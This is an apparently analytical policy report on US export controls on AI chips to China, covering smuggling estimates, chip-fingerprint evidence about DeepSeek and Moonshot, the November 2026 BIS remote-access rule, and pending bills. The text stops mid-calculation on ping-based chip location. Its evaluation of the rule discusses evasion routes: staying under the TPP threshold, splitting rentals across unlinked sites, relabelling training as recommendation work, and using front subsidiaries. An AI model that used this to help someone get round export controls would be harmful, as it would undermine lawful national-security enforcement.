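Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. This would roughly double China's stock of domestic computing power in a year, but Nvidia would still produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Epoch AI compared the two using TPP, which overstates the training power of Nvidia's newest chips, so the real gap is probably somewhat smaller. CFR had assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and still put its output at 4% of Nvidia's.

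Huawei's main problem is memory. China makes little high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei has relied on supplies from Samsung and SK Hynix that it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI estimated that about a third of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 will contain stockpiled or smuggled memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. An intelligence service could therefore increase China's computing power by smuggling memory to Huawei, without obtaining any Nvidia chips.

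Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2026. The site draws 170 megawatts and cost about $6.4 billion, but it has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### What $510 million of servers amounts to

Prosecutors in the New York case say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. They have not said how many chips this was, but a rough calculation is possible. Epoch AI equates the $2.5 billion of servers in the whole case with about 80,000 chips, or $31,250 per chip. With eight chips in each server, a server costs $250,000:

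$510 million ÷ $250,000 = 2,040 servers

2,040 × 8 = about 16,300 chips

Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips in the case were B200s, so the average chip had the computing power of about 1.76 H100s. The shipments would then equal about 29,000 H100s. If the servers all contained H100s and cost $280,000 each, as in the EarthMade case, the estimate falls to about 14,600.

The biggest AI data centre in the world at that time was xAI's Colossus 1, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The smuggled servers would have equalled around 15% of its computing power. They equal less than 3% of the computing power of Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

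The smuggled computing power looks much larger when compared with the clusters that Chinese developers use. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which are as fast as H100s at arithmetic. A buyer who got all of the smuggled servers and could connect them properly would have had about 14 times that much computing power. If the servers went to many buyers in small lots, they would have been more useful for running models than for training a large one.

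### The claim about DeepSeek

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication that summarised the report, the smugglers bought servers for data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia could legally sell them. Once inspectors had approved a site, the smugglers allegedly dismantled it and carried the servers into China in suitcases. A complete eight-chip server is much too heavy for a suitcase, so if this happened, the smugglers must have carried the servers in parts.

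Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom data centers" and had received no tips about them, but that it follows up any tip. Such centers could exist without Nvidia's knowledge. The Cipher Brief's summary doesn't identify The Information's sources.

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by Will DePue, added technical evidence on 12 November 2026. Before training a model, developers fill its weights with random numbers. The pattern of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of it survive training. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so DePue could search for the combination of chip and starting settings that reproduced the traces. The traces in DeepSeek's V3 matched the Hopper generation, and those in both versions of V4, released in April 2026, matched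 Blackwell.

This is strong evidence of which chip was used. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, so some would match by chance. He calculated that the best chance match would reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The best match for each of the six Blackwell models reached at least 49 sigma. He also reproduced the result for the smaller V4 model on real Blackwell chips.

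The traces are weaker evidence of smuggling. They identify the chip on which DeepSeek created the starting weights, but the company could have moved to other hardware for training. More importantly, they do not show where the chip was. DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells in Malaysia or Japan, as other Chinese companies did legally. It is now very likely that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but the claim that someone smuggled them into China for the company still depends on The Information's reporting and on US officials who have published no technical evidence.

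In July 2026, US officials made a similar accusation against Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. They said it had both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to Ferreira (2026), *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. DePue's method also matched Kimi K3 to Blackwell. Ferreira also writes that Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls.

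### Why Beijing discourages Nvidia purchases

Chinese import controls on Nvidia chips seem hard to reconcile with a spy agency that helps smugglers. Chinese officials barred the H20 in 2025 and have pushed for domestic suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The same article put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. The research firm TrendForce had expected Chinese suppliers to win about half of the market for high-end chips in 2026.

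The simplest explanation is that Beijing keeps out the chips that Huawei can replace but still wants the ones it can't. Huawei's Ascend 910C does arithmetic about five times as fast as an H20. Blackwell chips are much harder to replace. In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that replacing one Blackwell takes about four Ascends. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* found that estimate broadly reasonable. The explanation works less well for the H200, which is also faster than anything Huawei sells. If Chinese officials are the ones holding up H200 orders, they must have another reason.

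One possible reason is that smuggling does less harm to Huawei than open trade would. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, according to Epoch AI, and come without Nvidia's support. A company will pay that for a training run it cannot do otherwise, but it will probably use Huawei's Ascend chips for everything else. If Nvidia could sell freely, the same company might buy nothing from Huawei. A server that has already been smuggled in is also free of the American conditions on who may use licensed chips, and of the risk that Washington will stop the supply.

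The conflict may also be between parts of the Chinese state. The officials who promote domestic chips want Huawei to have customers, while the MSS, if the November report is right, wants Chinese AI companies to have the best hardware. Each could be pursuing its goal without the other's agreement. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is weaker.

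The difference between chips explains most of the policy, and the protection of Huawei could explain the rest. But no public document shows that Chinese leaders chose to block legal imports while allowing smuggling. The Moonshot case is consistent with a less organised explanation, in which a company wanted Blackwells and avoided any rules that prevented it from getting them. It is also consistent with the company having had help from the MSS, since the ministry could easily get a shipment past Chinese customs.

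### What the chips buy

The best Chinese models were about three to seven months behind the best American ones in late 2026, depending on who was measuring and what. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best American models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open models and the leading closed ones at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Neither measurement covers models that companies have built but not released. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

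The history of the Kimi models suggests that a shortage of computing power helps keep the gap open. Moonshot used Hopper chips for the version it released in January 2026 and, if DePue is right, Blackwells for the one in July. The Chinese company closest to the American leaders is therefore one that got the restricted chips. Chinese executives have complained about the shortage, and in January several played down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

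However, training a good model takes surprisingly few chips. DePue estimated that Moonshot needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months to train Kimi K3. With about 2 million H100-equivalents inside China, several companies could train such models at the same time even if the United States stopped nearly all smuggling. Some can train models without Nvidia chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model.

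Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) goes further and argues that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, many of which they published. It also links the controls to faster Chinese chip production. Both claims are plausible, but when a Chinese company publishes a way to train a model with half the computing power, an American company with ten times as many chips can use it too.

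The final training run also uses only a small part of the computing power a developer needs. The developer first runs many experiments, most of which fail, and a company with more chips can try more ideas. After training, the company has to run the model for its customers. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. Weaker demand and lower prices may explain much of the gap, but a company short of chips cannot serve many more users even if its model is almost as good.

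Ahmed blames the gap on export controls, but also on the immaturity of Chinese chips and software and an American crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Distillation lets a follower use less computing power than the leader did. If American companies stop it, the gap could widen even if the number of chips in China stays the same.

Computing power is probably a better explanation for Chinese companies' trouble getting ahead than for the size of their lag. Copying a proven method takes fewer chips than discovering it, which would explain why the lag is only a few months despite a much larger gap in hardware. This could change as AI systems do more of the research. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, at the center of the American debate over chip controls.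 A company that relies on AI systems to do research can run only as many of them as it has chips for, so a chip shortage would directly slow its research.

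## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

In November 2026 the US government issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of American AI chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dated its press release 15 November, put the rule on public display the next day, and brought it into force on 19 November. By then The New York Times had been publishing espionage allegations about Alice Huang for three weeks. Its report on the MSS's working group appeared two days after the rule took effect, so it did not cause the rule, but the officials who wrote the rule may have seen some of the same intelligence.

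Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia four days earlier. But before the scandal, on 31 August, Wang (2026) had reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that US restrictions could expand from shipments of chips to their remote use. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published before the rule's release, said that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since officials are unlikely to have drafted 132 pages of regulations in three weeks.

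### Renting chips before the rule

BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A cloud customer sends data to a machine and gets results back, but the machine stays where it is and the customer doesn't receive the software that runs on it, so BIS saw no export.

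That advice mattered much more after October 2022. A Chinese AI company then needed a licence to have H100s delivered to Shenzhen, and from November 2023 its Singapore subsidiary needed one too. But the company could rent the same chips from a Malaysian firm with no Chinese parent. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had rented the equivalent of about 1.03 million H100s abroad by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the computing power available to them.

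### The licence for data centres with Chinese customers

BIS put the new control on the chips that go into the data centre, and did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. An exporter needs a licence to send AI chips, or computers containing them, to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country. The D:5 group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

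Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 2,000 H100s for a data centre and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Under BIS's wording, the seller needs a licence for everything going into that data centre, including the 1,000 chips meant for other customers. This gives the company a good reason to put its Chinese customers in a separate building or turn them away.

The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, which is more generous than the presumption of denial that a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary faces when it wants to own the chips. Case-by-case review also lets the administration be strict or lenient, depending on relations with Beijing, without changing the rule.

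The new control depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so it can apply to a data centre in Japan or Norway. Some early press accounts described it differently. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that it applied to data centres in arms-embargoed countries, but those centres already needed licences.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

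BIS set the threshold for a "significant volume" at 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips that the Chinese customers can use. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic at the same speed as an H200, 1,979 trillion operations per second, so it has the same TPP of 15,832. The number of chips that reaches the limit is:

H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758

GB200 (Blackwell): 12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300

GB300 (Blackwell): 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

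The control applies above 12 million, so a data centre could rent out up to 757 H100s without a licence. These would fill about 95 servers, which would cost about $27 million at the price in the EarthMade case.

The limit is stricter for the GB300 than its usefulness in training would justify, because TPP counts its 4-bit performance in full. At 8 bits, 200 GB300s do the work of about 500 H100s. A Chinese company could therefore get more training power without a licence by renting H100s than by renting GB300s.

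Repeating DeepSeek's training run for V3 on 757 H100s would take 2.7 times as long as the original, which used 2,048 equally fast chips. If Moonshot needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months to train Kimi K3, as Will DePue estimated, the same job on 300 GB200s would take between 13 and 30 months, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. The threshold still allows ample computing power for adapting an existing model or serving a modest number of users.

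Existing rentals are far above the limit. Tencent arranged to use 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider, which is about 50 times what the rule allows.

### Linked data centres

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" so that operators can't easily avoid the limit for each data centre by splitting one large cluster between several buildings. The law firm Morrison Foerster described linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ordinary network connections can be enough for facilities to count as linked. The firm advised operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and recommended that companies send BIS comments on the threshold and the method of addition.

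Truly separate sites are much less useful for training, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. Separate sites are more useful for inference, since any site with a copy of the model can answer a user's question. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers and send each user's request to whichever site was free. BIS might argue that the sites were linked because the company's software balanced the workload between them, even though the providers might not know about each other.

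Spreading rented computing power across unconnected data centres to stay under the limit is unlikely to work on a large scale. Chinese companies would need about 1,360 such data centres to keep all the computing power they were renting at the end of 2025 without exceeding the limit at any of them.

### Existing customers and the 90-day deadline

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that requires a licence. Whoever makes the change must apply for the licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

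Data centres that were serving Chinese customers above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips to stay in business, but weaker for an operator that already has all the chips it wants and a customer committed for five to seven years. Many contracts in Southeast Asia run that long.

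### Recommendation systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social networks use to choose which products or videos to show people. Its stated reason was that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, which owns TikTok and rents computing power at Oracle's site in Johor, Malaysia.

The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within hours. A data-centre operator can write the permitted use into the contract and watch for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of chips exchanging data at full load for weeks. But companies train their recommendation systems too, so this pattern would not show which kind of work the chips were doing, and customers generally don't let operators inspect their programs. A Chinese company that does both kinds of work would have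 an incentive to describe as much of it as possible as recommendation.

### Licences for five countries

The other main part of the rule is aimed at smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS said these countries had a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

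Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the companies involved file monthly reports. This exemption applies only to the country licence. For example, Oracle only has to report chips it adds in Johor for an American bank, but a licence is required if it adds them so that ByteDance can train a large language model.

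The table shows how the two requirements combine.

| Use of the chips | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customers? |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company serves European customers from Malaysia | No, but monthly reports | No |
| The same company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese AI developer | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
| A Malaysian company serves Malaysian customers at home | Yes | No |
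| A Japanese company rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to a Chinese AI developer | No | Yes |
| A Japanese company rents 1,000 H100s in Japan for a Chinese shop's recommendation system | No | No |

The country licence would have been a significant obstacle in the New York server case, where only Super Micro's own staff were in a position to stop the orders. If the Southeast Asian company that placed them was in one of the five countries, the seller would now have to tell BIS about the buyer before shipping. BIS could compare the order with the company's data-centre space and with other applications, and lying to a government agency would be easier to prosecute than lying to a supplier. BIS would still have to detect the lie, which is difficult when the buyer has leases and an auditor's report to support it.

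### Chip factories

The rule also tightens checks on companies that make and package chips for others. Since 2025 BIS has told them to presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres, so many exports need a licence. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, this presumption could be overcome if BIS had approved the chip's designer or the company that packages it, or if the designer met a set of criteria that made it "authorized".

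The November rule removes some of these options for designers that are based, or have a parent company, in countries where AI chips require a licence. BIS wanted to stop companies from those countries using advanced factories elsewhere without American oversight. Without the rule, a Chinese firm might open a design office in Singapore, describe its AI processor as something else, and order it from a Taiwanese factory. The rule may also delay honest designers while a factory establishes that their chip is for phones.

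### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS used the same document to remove most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had announced 18 months earlier that it would not enforce. It removed the worldwide licence requirement and the planned control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It restored the older licence requirements for the country groups they had covered. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the rule that brings foreign-made chips under American law, which it needs because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

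A company in Germany or Japan can therefore buy as many advanced chips as it likes without a licence, as long as it has no Chinese parent and doesn't rent too many to Chinese customers. The Biden administration had wanted to limit the number of chips in most countries, but the Trump administration limits who uses them. It also singles out a few countries where it thinks sellers are most likely to be deceived.

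### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. Both are outside the Commerce Department, which includes BIS. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

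The press release does not explain the phrase, but it came out during a public quarrel over Megaspeed. On Friday 13 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed for months. "Commerce has the pen," he said, and suggested asking the Commerce Department about its internal processes, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, oversees BIS. Two days after Bessent's interview, the Commerce Department announced a major rule and credited it to the Treasury Department.

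The White House may have given the drafting to people who wanted a stricter policy than Lutnick did, or Commerce may have wanted the public, and perhaps Beijing, to know that it was not responsible for the rule. The Information's report that Commerce was finalising the rule suggests that its staff did at least some of the work.

Bessent's account of Megaspeed is also a little too simple. Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, reported that only Commerce had the power to act, but Commerce is only one member of the committee that votes on additions to the Entity List. If three departments were in favour, they might have outvoted Commerce, although as chair it could have done a lot to delay the vote.

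On 16 November, President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump did not take sides, saying he understood "both sides of it". This matters for the rule's future because BIS, which is part of Lutnick's department, will handle the licence applications.

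The Treasury's view of which chips China may have also doesn't match the regulations. Bessent complained that Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s". In January BIS had opened the way to sales of the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. Unless Bessent meant only arithmetic speed, the government has been prepared to license a chip that he said China should not get.

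### Does BIS have the authority?

The strongest legal argument against the rule relies on BIS's own past advice that renting out computing power is not an export. A critic can argue that BIS therefore cannot ban such rentals by attaching conditions to the machines. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and its sponsor, Michael Lawler, argued that the existing controls on physical exports did not cover it. A company challenging the rule could argue that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had the power.

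BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and that argument is sound when applied to new shipments. Sending 2,000 chips to Malaysia is clearly an export, and BIS has long required licences for goods that are harmless in themselves if the exporter knows they will go to a forbidden use, such as a Chinese supercomputer.

BIS's case is weaker for chips that were already in the data centre. Nobody ships a chip when a new Chinese customer logs on, so BIS has to argue that a change of customer is a transfer of the chip. Morrison Foerster also warned that the rule contains "significant but contestable" statements about whether earlier deployments with Chinese remote users were legal. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions will not want to accept those statements, because accepting them could expose the operators to penalties for business they thought was lawful.

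A similar argument arose in the spring, when BIS confirmed that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence. Officials disputed that the rules had ever had a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

A court may never decide the issue. BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it skip the usual period of public comment before a rule takes effect and exempts most export rules from ordinary judicial review. Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027 but must obey the rule in the meantime. A defendant in a criminal case could still raise the issue.

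The control's legal basis also limits it to exports, reexports and transfers involving overseas data centres, so it apparently does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. That gap is less worrying, since American investigators can demand records from a provider in Virginia much more easily than from one in Johor.

### Are these the right countries?

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questioned the choice of countries. Four of the five are easy to defend, because prosecutors in the American and Taiwanese cases have described routes through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and Megaspeed is based in Singapore. None of those cases involves Brazil, so BIS must either have other information about it or expect smugglers to go there next.

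Japan is a more surprising omission, because Taiwanese prosecutors say that eight servers reached China through Japan and Hong Kong. Smugglers could move their front companies to countries where buyers still need no licence. BIS can add those countries to the list, but it will usually learn about a new route only after smugglers have used it. Still, each move takes time, and an order for 1,000 AI servers would look normal in only a few countries.

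BIS could have required licences worldwide, as the Biden administration tried to do with the AI Diffusion Rule. That would have prevented routes from shifting to countries outside the rule, but it would also have made reliable buyers in dozens of countries wait for permission. The Trump administration had scrapped the Diffusion Rule partly because industry and allied governments objected to it.

### Evasion and enforcement

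A Chinese company could rent chips through a customer that appears to be Singaporean. BIS tried to prevent this by covering computing power provided "directly or indirectly" to a Chinese company, and by requiring data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. A cloud provider that rents 5,000 chips to an unknown reseller can no longer check only the reseller's registered address.

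However, people willing to fake leases and swap serial numbers will also fake ownership records. They could also exploit the exemption for American-owned buyers. Smugglers have allegedly already used a property company in Tampa as a front, and a similar company could set up a subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS would at least learn from the monthly reports that the subsidiary existed and how many chips it had bought, which might prompt a visit.

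Visits are less useful for finding illegal rentals than for finding smuggled chips. An inspector can switch on a server to check that it is real, but the machine looks the same whether its user is in Jakarta or Beijing. The inspector would need billing records, network logs and the identity of whoever ultimately pays. A foreign operator may refuse to hand these over, and BIS has to spread its officers over many more companies than before. Bureaucracy Times also questioned whether the bureau could enforce the rule and how much compliance would cost businesses.

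BIS responds that it does not need to catch everyone. Large cloud companies depend on a steady supply of American chips and have lawyers who will insist on compliance. If most of them stop serving Chinese AI developers, the remaining providers will be smaller and more expensive. The rule could therefore greatly reduce large-scale renting even if it is badly enforced against small operators.

The rule might also increase smuggling. Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips will pay more for smuggled ones, and if the November report is right, more of them will ask the MSS for help. Whether more chips get through depends on how well the licences for the five countries work.

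BIS wants foreign governments to help enforce its export controls. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. This could cause friction with countries such as Singapore, whose police investigated false declarations about servers but whose government does not enforce other countries' export controls. An American official might call that tolerating evasion, even though a Singapore official could regard it as normal for a sovereign state.

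### The trade truce with China

The rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. The two governments had a fragile trade truce, so Lutnick's caution about Megaspeed might have had a diplomatic motive.

Despite the trip, the rule took effect on 19 November as planned, and four days later BIS added Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore unit to the Entity List. The same day, China's foreign ministry mentioned no agreement when a reporter asked about Trump's wish to sell China only relatively backward chips. The two leaders may have reached a private understanding, but the public evidence suggests that the dispute is unresolved.

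The truce did suspend a different set of restrictions, the Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued on 30 September 2025. The rule automatically extends the Entity List to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms. According to the Federal Register notice of the suspension, indirect holdings count, and BIS adds together the shares of several listed owners. If one listed company owns 30% of a trading firm and another owns 25%, the rule requires exporters to treat the trading firm as if it were listed.

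The rule is meant to stop a listed company from doing business through a new subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Exporters expected it to return in November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES interpreted the extension as part of the truce in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

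China made matching concessions on 9 November. Its commerce ministry suspended export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The controls would otherwise bar Chinese firms from sending them "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The ministry also extended its suspension of measures against 11 entities on a separate blacklist. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) linked this second extension to trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September.

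The administration postponed the Affiliates Rule to preserve the truce and, a week later, issued the remote access rule, which could deprive Chinese AI companies of up to a third of their computing power. It may have treated the two differently because the Affiliates Rule affects trade in all kinds of goods, so suspending it is worth more to Beijing and to American exporters. The remote access rule affects fewer companies, and delaying it further would have been politically difficult after the Megaspeed allegations.

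The suspension now matters less for AI chips than it would have a few weeks earlier. The seven firms that BIS listed on 23 November are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where almost any buyer without an American parent needs a licence for advanced chips anyway. But if one of these firms has no Chinese parent and owns a subsidiary in Japan, an exporter could still sell chips to that subsidiary without a licence, unless the exporter knew they were for a forbidden use.

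## Bills in Congress on chip sales and chip tracking

BIS can suspend its own rules, as it did with the Affiliates Rule for the sake of the trade truce. A law would be harder for the administration to bargain away. By 3 December 2026, leaders in both houses of Congress wanted to attach three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act covers sales of AI chips, the Chip Security Act covers tracking them, and the MATCH Act covers the machines that make them. None had become law by 5 December. Earlier versions of all three are public, but negotiators have since changed some provisions.

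### The AI Overwatch Act

Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and four other senators. That version would require BIS to refuse every licence to send a "restricted" chip to a company in China, or to any company whose ultimate parent is in China. BIS could license weaker "covered" chips, but only after giving two congressional committees 30 days' notice.

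| Chip | TPP | Treatment under the April text |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Licence possible after notice to Congress |
| H200 | 15,832 | Licence possible after notice to Congress |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | Refused |
| Any data-centre chip first sold after 1 January 2026 | 4,800 or more | Refused |

A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, the same limit BIS set in January for case-by-case review. A chip is also restricted if its performance density is 21 or more, which covers most data-centre chips but not the H200, at about 19. The much lower limit for new chips would stop Nvidia from designing another processor for China that falls just under the main limit. The H20 is below the TPP limits but is still covered because of its memory bandwidth.

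The April text would also cancel existing licences for covered chips, including those for the H200. BIS would then have to refuse all new applications until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the department could largely decide how long the freeze lasted.

The part of the bill most relevant to the MSS sets out what BIS would have to do before approving a sale. BIS would have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence or surveillance work. If a country's law obliges people to help its security agencies, as China's 2017 intelligence law does, BIS would also have to explain how the licence conditions address this obligation.

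Faisal describes the 30 days as a window for Congress to block a sale, but the April text creates no special procedure for that. Congress would have to pass an ordinary law, which the president could veto.

The version in the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. By July, senators had shortened the ban from two years, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. If the president signed the bill in late December, the ban would last until at least the middle of 2028.

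The November rule left the policy on direct sales to China unchanged and lets BIS approve large rentals abroad case by case. The Overwatch Act would take away BIS's discretion over the strongest chips. Faisal reports that the bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick. If the final wording clearly gives BIS power over remote use, companies will lose their best legal argument against the November rule.

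### The MATCH Act

The third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would make it harder for Chinese companies to manufacture their own advanced chips. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

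American toolmakers have long complained that foreign rivals can sell Chinese factories equipment that American companies may not. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets. Under the April text, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have 150 days to adopt controls like the American ones, with one possible extension of 90 days. If they did not, the US government would apply its own controls to their companies' machines, on the legal basis that the machines contain American technology. The controls would expire after five years.

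The bill covers all deep-ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which are a generation older than the machines China already cannot buy. It also covers tools for making the vertical connections through stacked memory chips. Those tools matter because high-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main bottleneck.

Servicing may matter as much as sales, because lithography machines need regular maintenance and parts. The April text required the government to refuse licences for servicing machines at the Chinese factories covered by the bill. Faisal reports that negotiators softened this, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission for servicing but would not face an outright ban. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

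The November rule affected chipmaking only by tightening checks on who may order AI chips from foreign factories. The MATCH Act would instead restrict what Chinese factories can produce. It would not address smuggled Nvidia servers, and a shortage of Huawei chips could make those servers more valuable.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of it as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad within a year of the act becoming law. The mechanism would verify that nobody has diverted the chips to China or another embargoed country.

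The department could choose inspections, company attestations, timed signals or another method, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Huizenga's text does not direct it to require a kill switch, which would disable a smuggled chip, or any physical change to the hardware. The department could waive the requirements if they hurt American companies' competitiveness too much and other conditions were met.

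The country licences in the November rule apply before a sale, and only in five countries. Tracking would continue after delivery and could also cover Japan or Vietnam. But the requirement would apply only to chips exported or transferred after it takes effect, so it would not help find the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably already brought into China. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031.

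### How a timed signal limits a chip's location

The most technical option in the bill is "ping-based location verification". A server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

Maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

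Suppose a server in Singapore asks for a reply from a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, and gets one after 10 milliseconds:

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

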